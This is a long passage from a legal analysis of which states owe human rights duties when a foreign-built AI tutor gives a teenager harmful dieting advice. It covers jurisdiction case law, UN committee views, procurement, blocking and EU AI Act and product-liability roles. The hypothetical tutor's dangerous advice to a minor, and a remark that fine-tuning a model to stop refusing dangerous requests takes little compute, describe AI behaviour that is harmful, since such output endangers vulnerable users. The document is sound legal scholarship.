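Emissions come from farming, heating, transport and other basic activities, and their effects are diffuse and hard to trace. The Court also worried that, under the applicants' test, almost anyone in the world could claim to be within the jurisdiction of any European state, and states could not know in advance to whom they owed duties. It thought this would turn the Convention into a global climate treaty.

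Finally, the Court denied that its ruling left anyone unprotected, because each state must answer for its own share of the problem. On the same day, it found that Switzerland had breached the Convention through its weak climate policy, in a case that an association of older Swiss women had brought against their own government.

The judges said their ruling covered only climate change and did not address questions that might arise from "more localised transboundary environmental harm", such as pollution from one factory near a border. They also did not overturn the surveillance cases, and five months later the Chamber in the EncroChat case relied on *Wieder*.

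### The wider approach

The UN committees and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accept that controlling the source of a foreseeable harm is enough for a state to owe duties to people abroad, but each body states the test differently.

The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, addressed harm to people abroad in its General Comment 36 (2018) on the right to life. Paragraph 22 covers activities that take place wholly or partly in a state's territory but have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people elsewhere. States must take legislative and other measures to make those activities, expressly including those of companies based in their territory, consistent with that right. The duty covers only threats to life, but the Committee accepts that a state can breach it even if nobody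 dies, so it could apply to a model's advice that puts a teenager in hospital.

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights monitors a covenant that protects rights such as health and education. The covenant's general clause on states' obligations does not mention territory or jurisdiction. In its General Comment 24 (2017), on business, the Committee concluded that states must take steps to prevent and redress abuses abroad by companies they can control, including any company with its seat or main place of business in their territory. A state breaches this duty if it fails to take reasonable measures that could have prevented a foreseeable violation, even if the state itself did not foresee it. The Committee added that a state does not exercise extraterritorial jurisdiction when it requires a company at home to check its operations abroad.

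The Committee on the Rights of the Child used weaker language on children online. Its General Comment 25 (2021) asks states to "consider measures" to protect children's rights in companies' operations abroad, as long as there is a reasonable link between the state and the conduct. The committee took a firmer line in *Sacchi* (2021), a complaint about climate change by sixteen children against Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. It held that children abroad are within a state's jurisdiction if the state has effective control over the sources of emissions and its acts or omissions are causally linked to reasonably foreseeable harm. It rejected the complaint, however, because the children had not tried the national courts first.

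The committee in *Sacchi* borrowed its test from the Inter-American Court's Advisory Opinion 23/17 (2017), on the environment. The court reasoned that a state that controls an activity on its territory can stop it from injuring people across the border, so the victims fall within the state's jurisdiction if the activity caused the violation. In Advisory Opinion 32/25 (2025), on the climate emergency, the court called for a heightened standard of due diligence and for laws requiring companies to examine their effects on human rights and the climate along their whole value chain.

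In *Duarte Agostinho*, the Strasbourg judges said that *Sacchi* and the 2017 opinion both rest on a different notion of jurisdiction, which their own case law does not recognise.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, did not settle the disagreement in its climate opinion of July 2025. It recalled that human rights treaties can apply when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory, but it did not decide when a state does so, since that depends partly on the wording of each treaty. It did decide that customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that they can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies.

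This may be the kind of rule Besson had in mind when she acknowledged that other parts of international law might prohibit negligent harm abroad. But it is mainly a duty between states, so it could give D, but not the student, a complaint against A. The Court was also speaking about the environment, so a government would have to persuade judges to extend the rule to a chatbot's advice.

### Binding treaties and contested readings

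The treaties bind the states that have ratified them. The general comments are committees' interpretations of those treaties and are not binding, but they still carry influence. In a 2010 judgment, the International Court of Justice said that it should give "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the civil and political rights covenant, though it was not obliged to follow it. A committee's decision on an individual complaint, such as *Sacchi*, is not a court judgment.

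Advisory opinions answer questions from states or international bodies and do not order any state to do anything. The Inter-American Court nevertheless expects members of its system to check their national law against its opinions. A final judgment of the European Court of Human Rights binds the losing state, and other members know that the Court will normally interpret the Convention the same way in cases against them. In Europe, binding judgments therefore support the narrow approach, while the wider approach rests mostly on interpretation.

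For the two countries that build most frontier models, the gap is larger still.

| Treaty | Source of the interpretation | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | General Comment 36 | Party since 1992 | Signed in 1998 but never ratified; still applies in Hong Kong and Macao |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | General Comment 24 | Signed in 1977 but never ratified | Party since 2001 |
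| Convention on the Rights of the Child | General Comment 25, *Sacchi* | Signed in 1995 but never ratified | Party since 1992 |
| American Convention on Human Rights | Advisory Opinions 23/17 and 32/25 | Signed in 1977 but never ratified | Not a party |
| European Convention on Human Rights | *Wieder*, *Duarte Agostinho* | Not a party | Not a party |

Neither country lets individuals bring complaints to the committees under the three UN treaties in the table. The committees can only criticise the two countries in periodic reviews.

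The United States has ratified only one treaty in the table, the civil and political rights covenant, and it denies that this treaty applies abroad. Article 2 obliges a state to respect and ensure the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads "and" to mean that a person must meet both conditions, which excludes anyone outside its territory. It can cite the drafting history in support. In 1950 Eleanor Roosevelt, the American delegate, proposed adding the reference to territory so that the United States would not have to secure covenant rights for people in the countries it then occupied.

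The Human Rights Committee rejects this reading and extends the covenant to anyone within a state's power or effective control. The International Court of Justice concluded in 2004 that the covenant applies to what a state does when it exercises its jurisdiction abroad. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued in a 2010 memorandum that the duty to *respect* rights applies wherever American officials have effective control, and that only the duty to *ensure* rights, which includes protecting people from others, is limited to US territory. The government did not adopt his view, and its delegation repeated the territorial position before the Committee in 2014.

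If Koh's distinction had prevailed, the covenant would have restrained an American agency that used a model against people under its control abroad. It would still not have required the US government to protect the student from an American company.

China's position is nearly the reverse. It has not ratified the covenant that General Comment 36 interprets, but it is a party to the treaties on health and on children, which bear more directly on the student's case. In a 2014 review, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights urged China to make companies legally responsible for violating those rights in their projects abroad. That recommendation would clearly cover a Chinese developer whose tutor harmed a child in D, but the child could not take China before any international court or committee to enforce it.

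### An agency that reads foreigners' messages

How much the choice of approach matters depends on what the home state does. Suppose first that an intelligence agency in A intercepts messages from D and has a language model sort and summarise them. If A is a party to the European Convention, *Wieder* applies directly and the senders are within A's jurisdiction. Using a model instead of analysts would not obviously help the government, even if it argued that a machine's reading intrudes on nobody until an officer opens the summary. The Court already counts searching as part of the main interference, and a model that reads every message searches more thoroughly than a system that uses a list of selectors.

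In both surveillance cases the Court relied on evidence that the agents had worked from their own country. If A's agency instead ran the model in a data centre in B, its lawyers could argue that the search took place in B. The senders could reply that officers in A chose the targets, gave the instructions and used the results. The Court has not ruled on such an arrangement.

The wider approach reaches the same conclusion more directly, since the state itself is interfering with people's rights. In 2014 the Human Rights Committee told the United States that its surveillance should respect privacy regardless of the nationality or location of the people watched. By contrast, a US appeals court reasoned in 2019 that a communication occurs where the person is, wherever the interception device may be. Under US constitutional law, a foreigner abroad therefore gains no protection from the rule against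 unreasonable searches when an agency collects their messages inside the United States. The European Court of Human Rights, which noted the US decision in its survey of foreign rulings, rejected a very similar argument from the British government.

### A developer that the home state leaves alone

A has taken no action in the student's case. It has no law on chatbots for minors, the developer trained and released its model lawfully, and the harm happened in D. Under the Strasbourg approach, he is outside A's jurisdiction, although A could have required the developer to test for dangerous dieting advice. If he sued the developer in A's courts, A would owe him a fair hearing, as Switzerland owed the South African runner Caster Semenya in the Court's 2025 ruling, but nothing more.

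His best argument would start from what the Court left open. A chatbot is in some ways closer to a factory on a border than to the world's emissions. It comes from one company, so he would not have to show how thousands of sources combined to hurt him. The transcript records what it told him, and he belongs to a definable group of customers. But the Court's requirement of control over the person does not depend on the number of sources. A judge who applied it as written would reject his complaint too, which is the more likely outcome.

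The UN committees would probably accept that A owed him a duty, because the developer operates from A, his illness was foreseeable if earlier users had come to similar harm, and the model gave him the advice directly. A would then have to show that it had taken reasonable steps. Due diligence does not require A to guarantee his safety, so A might have done enough if it had required sensible testing and age safeguards, even though the tutor failed.

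The committees do not accept every such claim. In *Yassin v. Canada* (2017), Palestinian villagers complained that Canada had failed to regulate two companies registered in Quebec that were building housing for Israeli settlers on the village's land. The Human Rights Committee agreed that a state may have to prevent its companies from impairing rights abroad. But it declared the complaint inadmissible because the villagers had not shown a close enough connection between Canada's obligations, the companies' conduct and the effects on them. A student who could show only that A had no AI law might fail for the same reason, and would have a stronger claim with evidence that A's regulators knew about the dieting problem.

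### A release that the home state approves

Now suppose that A requires a licence before release, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would in the United States. Officials see from the test results that the model sometimes encourages extreme diets, and approve it anyway. The European Court of Human Rights would probably give the same answer, even though A may seem more deeply involved. Approving a model is a decision at home with effects abroad, like refusing a visa, and the Court has repeatedly found such effects insufficient. A licence also does not by itself make the company's conduct the state's own.

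An order to withdraw a model would fall under the same rule. The US government's June 2026 licensing order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which affected users in dozens of countries. Even if the United States had been a party to the European Convention, those users would have struggled to show that it had jurisdiction over them.

Under the wider approach, approval makes A's position worse, because A clearly controlled the release and its own files would prove that it foresaw the harm. In *Munaf v. Romania* (2009), the Romanian embassy in Baghdad had handed a man to American forces. The Human Rights Committee accepted that a state can be responsible as a link in the causal chain leading to a violation elsewhere if the violation was a necessary and foreseeable consequence, judged by what the state knew at the time. It found that Romania was not responsible on the facts, but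 a state whose regulator had read a report on the danger that later materialised would find it harder to avoid responsibility.

This could discourage governments from testing models, because a state that doesn't test can plead ignorance of what might go wrong. General Comment 24 weakens that defence, because it covers harm that was reasonably foreseeable and not only harm the government foresaw. Even so, a complainant will find it easier to prove what an official wrote down than what an official should have found out.

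### Duties without limit

The worry in *Duarte Agostinho* about where responsibility would end is serious for AI. A popular model may have a billion users a week. If control over the source is enough to establish jurisdiction, all of them are within the home state's jurisdiction when they open the app, and so may be people who never use it but are harmed by someone who does. No treaty obliges a government to run a health service or a police force for such a population, and a test that seemed to imply such a duty would be absurd.

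Defenders of the wider approach reply that the duty attaches to the activity a state controls, so A must regulate its developer but need not govern D. Protecting more people adds little to the burden, because a safeguard in the model protects everyone who uses it. In this respect, the wider approach suits AI better than climate change. A government that cuts emissions has to change transport, farming and heating, while one that requires a test before release has to deal with a handful of companies.

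They also point out that a victim must prove a causal link and foreseeable harm. These conditions would exclude many claims, though perhaps fewer than their defenders expect. Foreseeability would exclude few when a model has a billion users, since almost any kind of accident will happen to somebody. Requiring the causal link to be direct would exclude more. The tutor itself advised the student, whereas when a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the criminal's own choice comes between the developer and the victim.

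The remaining disagreement is about when a court should apply these conditions. In Strasbourg, jurisdiction is a preliminary question that a state should be able to answer before anyone examines its conduct. *Sacchi* and Advisory Opinion 23/17 make causation part of the test for jurisdiction, so a court may have to try much of the case to find out whether it can hear it. That objection is strong for a climate complaint against 32 governments, but weaker when the facts are a transcript, a test report and one company's decision to release a model.

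The Court's assurance that nobody would go unprotected also doesn't apply well to AI. It works when people in A face the same danger as people in D. A teenager in A could complain to his own government about the tutor, and if A then required the developer to fix the model, later students in D would benefit. But the tutor's safeguards might work well in A's language and fail in D's, or the developer might sell the tutor only abroad. Nobody in A would then have grounds to complain, and D, which does have a duty to its residents, might not be able to change the model.

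A narrower rule could meet most of the objection. A home state might owe protection to people abroad only against a specific danger in an identifiable product, where it knew or should have known of the danger and the receiving state could not realistically remove it. This rule would cover the student if the dieting problem was known and D could do no more than block the app, but it would not cover diffuse effects such as lost jobs or a coarser public debate. It would also avoid making A overrule D on matters D can decide for itself, such as the age at which children may use a chatbot. The Strasbourg Court could develop the rule from what it left open about localised harm, but it would first have to relax its insistence on control over the person. The furthest it has extended that idea is to violence by a state's own agents, including beatings, shootings and military attacks.

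## What the country where a model is used owes its own residents

Jurisdiction is an obstacle to the student's claim against A, but not to his claim against D, where he lives. D has almost certainly accepted the relevant duties, since every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The open question is how much D must do about a product it did not make and cannot inspect.

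D's duties to him depend partly on who bought the tutor. If his parents bought it, D has a duty to protect him by taking reasonable steps against harm by private companies. If a state school bought it, D also has a duty to respect his rights in what its own staff do.

### Steps within a state's own power

The European Court of Human Rights' human trafficking case *Rantsev v. Cyprus and Russia* (2010) shows how judges divide these duties when a harm begins in one country and ends in another. Oxana Rantseva, a twenty-year-old Russian, went to Cyprus in March 2001 to work in a cabaret on an "artiste" visa. She left the job after three days. The cabaret's manager later found her, took her to the police and asked them to detain her as an illegal immigrant. The police found no reason to hold her and told him to collect her. Within about two hours she was dead below the balcony of a flat where he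 had taken her. Her father brought a complaint against both countries.

Russia argued that it had no responsibility for events in Cyprus. The Court replied that the alleged trafficking had started in Russia, so it could examine what Russia might have done "within the limits of its own territorial sovereignty". It found that Russia should have investigated who recruited her. It did not blame Russia for failing to stop her leaving, because Russian officials had known of no specific danger to her. The Court criticised Cyprus more heavily, because its visa scheme gave women little protection from cabaret managers and its police had ignored signs of trafficking.

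Under *Rantsev*, a state must have adequate laws and procedures, and it must act in a particular case if its officials knew or should have known that someone was in danger. For both duties, the Court requires only measures within the state's powers.

D therefore has to answer for what it could have done at home, such as requiring age checks, making the firm in C show test results before selling to teenagers, or warning parents and schools, but not for the training of the model in A. After the injury it should investigate, even if the evidence is abroad. The Court criticised Cyprus for not asking Russia to help it interview two women who had worked with Rantseva and gone home. By the same reasoning, an investigator in D who needs conversation logs from B or test records from A should at least ask for them, though D is not at fault if A refuses.

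The newness of a technology excuses a state's failure to protect its residents only for a short time. *K.U. v. Finland* (2008) concerned a sexual advertisement that somebody placed on a dating site in 1999 in the name of a twelve-year-old boy. Finnish law did not let the police obtain the person's identity from the internet provider. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the argument that the law had needed time to catch up, because people knew by then that criminals could use the internet anonymously, and child sexual abuse had been a public issue for years. It held that Finland should have had rules that balanced the confidentiality of users against the protection of children.

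A government in 2026 could hardly claim not to know that teenagers ask chatbots about their health. But *K.U.* did not prescribe what the Finnish law should contain, and no judgment requires D to pass an AI statute. General rules on consumer protection and child safety might be enough if a regulator can and does apply them to chatbots. The duty to act in a particular case depends more on what officials had been told. The first student to fall ill would have a weak claim on this point, unless parents had already complained to the regulator and it had done nothing.

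### What a state should foresee

In June 2026 the UN human rights office published a study (A/HRC/62/33) of what due diligence requires of states in relation to AI. According to García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the study's central claim is that AI needs no new legal category. The office traces due diligence to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, over a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farms in the United States, and to the *Corfu Channel* case, over mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. Both cases concerned what one state owes another, so the human rights treaties are a firmer basis for what a state owes its own residents. The office also relies on the Inter-American Court's 2025 climate opinion.

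According to the office, as in General Comment 24, a state must act when harm is foreseeable, even if it did not know of the specific danger. Researchers have documented biased and discriminatory results, as well as errors that spread through automation, so states "know or ought to know" about them. García Salamanca thinks this standard, combined with the study's precautionary approach, effectively requires the state to prove that a system is safe, rather than the victim to prove harm.

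That goes further than the European Court of Human Rights has gone. Researchers have now documented almost every way in which a language model can fail, so a state that ought to know the literature ought to foresee nearly every failure. This standard is sensible for deciding whether D should have some rules on chatbots and children, but much less useful for deciding whether D should have stopped this tutor in this month, since it would apply equally to thousands of products. The study also does not bind any court, and a student who took D to Strasbourg would still have to show what officials knew or should have known.

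The office also describes "jurisdictional gaps". Hardware makers, cloud companies, data brokers, labelling contractors and deployers may work in different countries, and no single state oversees the whole chain. Its example is exploitative work in data labelling, where foreseeable harm is not effectively regulated. The student's case has a similar gap, although D has the power to make rules. D's regulator can see the app on sale, but the tests that might have predicted the dieting advice are in A, the logs are in B, and the instructions that shaped the tutor are in C. The office recommends international cooperation and common standards. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, it also says states should regulate everyone along the chain and give supervisors the power to order independent audits of high-risk systems. D can write that power into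 law, but an auditor still needs access to the model.

According to the study, due diligence may require a state not to deploy a system at all if it cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks. The study applies this to law enforcement, border control and migration, welfare and military uses. The European Court of Human Rights has already given the precautionary principle some support. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about a gold mine that used cyanide, the Court accepted that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay proportionate measures against serious damage.

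The argument against using unproven AI systems is strongest for a police force or a welfare office, because a wrong decision can take away someone's liberty or income and the government can decline to buy the system. Even there, declining has a drawback, since the old procedure may also have been slow or biased. The argument is weaker for banning a private service that people choose to use. A ban on all unproven AI tutors would take them from students who have no other help, and it would restrict what people may read and ask.

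The study has little to offer when a government ignores it. García Salamanca notes that it does not explore how to enforce these duties against states without the political will or the technical capacity to assess risks. The study closes by recommending that states use the office's advisory services. The High Commissioner, Volker Türk, also made only an appeal in September 2026, when he wrote to governments and AI developers urging them to act on "unprecedented risks", as CNA reported in *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

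A country that has the capacity to regulate AI may still lack the will. In the United Kingdom, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year examining how well existing law protects people from AI, and received over seventy written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes a "patchy and confused" set of laws with no single body to coordinate regulators, which leaves some people without redress. The committee asked for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government's deadline to reply passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The report could still help a claimant, because after September 2026 ministers could not easily say that they had not been told about the gaps.

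### When the state is the customer

A government that buys a foreign model for its schools or hospitals has more control and more responsibility than one that regulates a private sale. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025, A/HRC/59/53) draws on more than 75 written submissions to examine states and companies that use AI systems without developing them.

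The Working Group points out that people can usually leave a company whose AI they dislike but cannot leave the tax office or the welfare system. Harm in public services can therefore be particularly severe, and states have tended to analyse it only afterwards. Its examples include the Dutch government's System Risk Indication, a tool for detecting benefit fraud, which a court in The Hague stopped in 2020. In Nigeria, a register for emergency cash payments during the pandemic may have excluded people because its automated criteria included having a mobile phone and a bank account.

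Officials buying AI from abroad have few developers to choose from, so they can become locked in to one supplier. The supplier knows far more than the buyer about how the system works, and procurement teams have little time to question its claims. Developers train most systems mainly in English, which makes them less accurate in other languages. The Working Group concentrated on AI built for specific tasks. Its concerns are harder to address with general-purpose models, because a buyer cannot easily assess every use that staff will find for them.

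A government buying AI can use the contract to demand what a regulator may struggle to obtain. Chile uses its standard terms to ask AI suppliers for statistical measures of fairness, extra data protection and analyses of bias. The European Union drafted model clauses for public buyers in 2023, and Rwanda's national AI policy provides for training procurement staff. These remain the better examples. Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, highlights the Working Group's finding that states are "largely procuring and deploying AI systems without adequate safeguards", and thinks legislatures need to be far more decisive. The Working Group also criticises gaps in the new laws, including the Council of Europe's AI convention, which lets each party decide how far to cover companies that are not acting for public authorities.

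Even a good procurement contract cannot guarantee supply, and would not have overridden the American order of June 2026 against Anthropic. A state that runs a public service on a foreign model needs a fallback, because its duties to patients and pupils continue when the model goes offline.

Regulators also find it easier to control their own government than a foreign company. In 2022 the Danish data protection authority suspended the use of Google's Chromebooks and Workspace software in the municipality of Helsingør, which had bought them for all its primary schools. The authority was concerned about an unmitigated risk that personal data would go to Google. Because it could give the order to a Danish municipality, it did not need to enforce anything in California.

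If a state school had assigned the tutor to the student, D could not put all the blame on the firm in C. In *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held Ireland responsible for failing to protect a girl whom a teacher had sexually abused in 1973 at a primary school managed by the Catholic Church. Ireland had left the running of the school to others without an effective system for detecting and reporting abuse. The Court did not require proof that officials knew about this teacher, because the state knew from its own prosecutions how common such crimes were. Bad dieting advice is a different kind of harm, and the Court might ask less of a state in preventing it. But the same reasoning could be used against a ministry that gave every fifteen-year-old a chatbot and nobody to report problems to.

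### Limits on blocking and fining a foreign service

A state can also violate rights by regulating too much. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information across borders. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, for a listed aim such as protecting health, and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society.

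In *Case of Gritsevich and Others v. Russia* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights decided 24 applications together on 22 January 2026, two of them from Twitter and Meta. In December 2020 Russia had made it an offence for platforms to ignore removal requests from Roskomnadzor, its telecommunications regulator. In 2021 Roskomnadzor told both companies to remove posts about protests in support of Alexei Navalny, the opposition politician. The requests relied on decisions by the Prosecutor General's Office but covered more than the web addresses listed in those decisions. A Moscow court fined Twitter 27.9 million roubles and Meta 70 million, roughly $380,000 and $950,000 at the time.

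The three judges unanimously found that Russia had violated the companies' freedom of expression by suppressing political speech and imposing excessive penalties. They gave almost no further reasons, because three-judge committees deal with cases to which settled case law applies. The reasons are in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), about similar requests to YouTube.

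In that case Russia had fined Google for leaving up videos that criticised the government, reported on the war in Ukraine or supported LGBTQ rights. Google had blocked some material inside Russia and refused to remove the rest. Some of the fines were based on turnover and came to billions of roubles. The Court held that the penalties, and the threat of more, put pressure on Google to censor its platform and so interfered with Google's freedom to pass on information. The Russian courts had accepted the authorities' classification of the material as unlawful without asking whether removal was necessary. As McGonagle explains in a legal summary, the judgment also covered penalties for refusing to carry content, because Russia had punished Google over the account of a television channel whose owner was under Western sanctions.

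A foreign AI developer can rely on the European Convention on Human Rights against a state that fines it. Twitter and Meta were American companies, and the only question of jurisdiction the European Court of Human Rights discussed was timing, since Russia left the Convention system in September 2022. A state that ordered a chatbot not to discuss an opposition leader, and fined the developer for refusing, would have a weak case. An order to repeat the government's account of a war might be just as hard to defend, given what the Court said about forcing Google to carry a channel.

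States can still regulate foreign services under these judgments. Article 10 protects political speech most strongly and advice to a child on extreme dieting much less. If D issued an order, based on evidence and open to appeal, requiring the firm in C to stop its tutor from giving minors such advice, *Gritsevich* would be a poor argument against it. *K.U.* would support D, because the Court held in that case that freedom of expression must sometimes yield to the protection of children.

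The Twitter and Meta applications also did not settle whose expression a chatbot's answer is. Both companies hosted posts that other people had written, whereas a developer's model generates the answer itself. The Court has not decided whether that answer is the developer's speech. Users may not need that question decided, because they have their own right to receive information. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), three law academics won a case over a block on YouTube that had lasted more than two years, because they used YouTube for their work and had no equivalent source. A year earlier, in *Akdeniz v. Turkey*, the Court had rejected a complaint from a user of two blocked music sites, partly because he could find music elsewhere. The student in D could probably switch to another tutor. A researcher whose work depended on one particular model might have a better claim.

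The breadth of a block also matters. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court had blocked every site on Google's hosting service, including a doctoral student's academic pages, in order to block one website. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 34 (2011) similarly says that restrictions should generally concern specific content, and that generic bans on particular sites are incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

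This is harder to apply to a model than to a web page. A platform can delete a single post, but to prevent a single answer a developer has to filter a whole subject or retrain the model. A filter that stops dangerous dieting advice may also stop a teenager from asking how to get help with an eating disorder. If the developer decides that a small market is not worth the effort of complying, it may withdraw, and a narrow order will have the effect of a ban. D should therefore ask what the developer can change before deciding what to order, and explain in the order why a lesser measure would not protect children.

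## Who is responsible along the supply chain

Before D can order a change to the tutor, it has to know who is responsible for making it. The developer in A, the firm in C, and anyone who resells the app or uses it in a school all control part of the product. EU law has the most detailed rules for dividing duties among them, so suppose again that D is an EU member state.

### Roles under the AI Act

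The AI Act assigns duties by role, and a company's role depends on what it does. The table uses the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* for every role except downstream modifier, which the Act does not define.

| Role | Who holds it | In the student's case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model | Whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name | The developer in A |
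| Downstream modifier | A company that changes someone else's model and supplies the result | The firm in C, if it fine-tunes the model |
| Provider of a system | Whoever does the same as a model provider, but for an AI system | The firm in C |
| Authorised representative | A person in the EU with a written mandate from a provider | The developer's appointee in the EU |
| Importer | A person in the EU who first markets a system there under a foreign company's name | Nobody, if the firm in C sells subscriptions directly |
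| Distributor | Anyone else in the chain who makes the system available in the EU | A school supplier that resells the app |
| Deployer | Whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for personal purposes | A school, but not the student or his parents |

One company can hold several roles. Most duties of importers, distributors and deployers apply only to high-risk systems. For these systems, an importer must check that the provider has assessed the system and appointed a representative. A distributor must check the safety marking and the instructions. A deployer must follow those instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system and keep its logs. An importer or distributor of an ordinary homework app has almost no duties under the Act.

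### How responsibility moves under Article 25

Article 25 determines who is responsible for a high-risk system after someone other than its original provider rebrands or changes it. It starts to apply at the same time as the other high-risk rules. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider in three situations.

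- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A publisher in D that sold an exam-marking version of the tutor under its own brand would become the provider, although it could agree a different division of duties with the firm in C.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk. The change must be one that the first provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that such a system must pass before sale, and it must affect compliance or alter the system's purpose.
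- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. A school that used the homework tutor to award grades could become a provider this way.

A system's intended purpose is whatever its provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The firm in C can therefore keep its tutor out of the high-risk category largely through how it describes the product. A school that uses the tutor contrary to that description takes on the provider's duties.

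It is unclear when someone using a general-purpose chatbot becomes a provider of a high-risk system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of university staff who use a chatbot to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the students' answers by hand. A low threshold would turn many such users into providers. Agents make the question harder, because Article 25 assumes that a person chose the new purpose, but an agent with access to an organisation's files might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

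Risk can also change without a substantial modification. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses systems from several vendors. One scores patients' surgical risk, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor releases a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it on and may perform worse, yet every vendor's role stays the same.

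When responsibility moves, the first provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new one. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The first provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the school with all of a provider's duties and no help in meeting them.

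### The one-third rule

Article 25 of the EU AI Act deals with systems, and the Act does not say when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

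Modifiers often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they cannot reasonably be expected to know and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of a legal threshold. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The table applies the rule to three invented models.

| Original model | Operations in training | Threshold if known | Fallback if unknown |
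|---|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose model | 3 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Large model without systemic risk | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Model with systemic risk | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Suppose the firm in C uses school textbooks to fine-tune the model with systemic risk, and the fine-tuning takes 10²² operations. That is one six-thousandth of the compute used in the original training and one two-thousandth of the threshold, so the developer in A remains the only provider of the model.

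A larger company might modify the same model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about 8% of the original. If it knows the original figure, it is well below the threshold. If the developer has kept that figure secret and the company cannot estimate it, the company exceeds the fallback and takes on the legal duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk. The gap between the fallback and the true threshold is wider for the large model without systemic risk. The fallback there is one-ninetieth of the true threshold, so a modification of about 1% would exceed the fallback.

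If a modifier counts as a provider under the EU AI Act, its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification and the data used for it. If it is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. If the model it modified has systemic risk, it must also notify the Commission and meet the extra safety duties for such models.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as forward-looking. The test's main weakness is that computing power is a poor guide to what the training changed. For example, training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little computing power. The Commission justifies the rule in its guidelines partly on the ground that an original developer cannot foresee how a very large modification will change systemic risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of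 smaller ones. Because the figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous change as significant, though someone modifying a model would not expect this from reading the guidelines.

Who counts as the modifier can also be unclear. If the firm in C fine-tunes the model through the developer's API, the developer keeps control of the weights, and the Commission says this control may be an important factor in deciding which of them made the change.

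### Liability for a defective product

The student may get compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), though not under the AI Act. The directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products without proof that anyone was careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A tutor launched earlier generally stays under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether that one covers software.

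The student would have to show that the AI tutor was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must take into account the needs of the group the product is meant for, in this case teenagers.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive sets out who else can be liable:

1. The manufacturer remains liable wherever it is based. So does the maker of a defective component that made the whole product defective.
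2. The importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable alongside it.
3. If there is neither an importer nor a representative, the fulfilment service provider is liable, meaning a company that stores, packs or dispatches the goods.
4. If the injured person cannot identify anyone in the EU from the steps above, a distributor is liable unless it names such a person, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.
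5. An online platform is liable on the same terms as a distributor, but only if it presents the product so that an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader under its control, was the supplier.

The firm in C is the tutor's manufacturer, but it has no office in the EU. It sells subscriptions directly, so there may be no importer. The AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative, but a homework app probably isn't high-risk. Subscriptions need no storage or shipping, so there is no fulfilment service provider. The app store isn't responsible if it makes clear that the firm is the seller.

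The student's best defendant in the EU may therefore be the representative the developer had to appoint for its model. The directive treats a digital service that a product depends on as a component, and the tutor cannot work without the API. If the model was defective and made the tutor defective, the developer is liable as a component maker, and its representative arguably is too. No court has decided whether a representative appointed under the AI Act takes on this liability.

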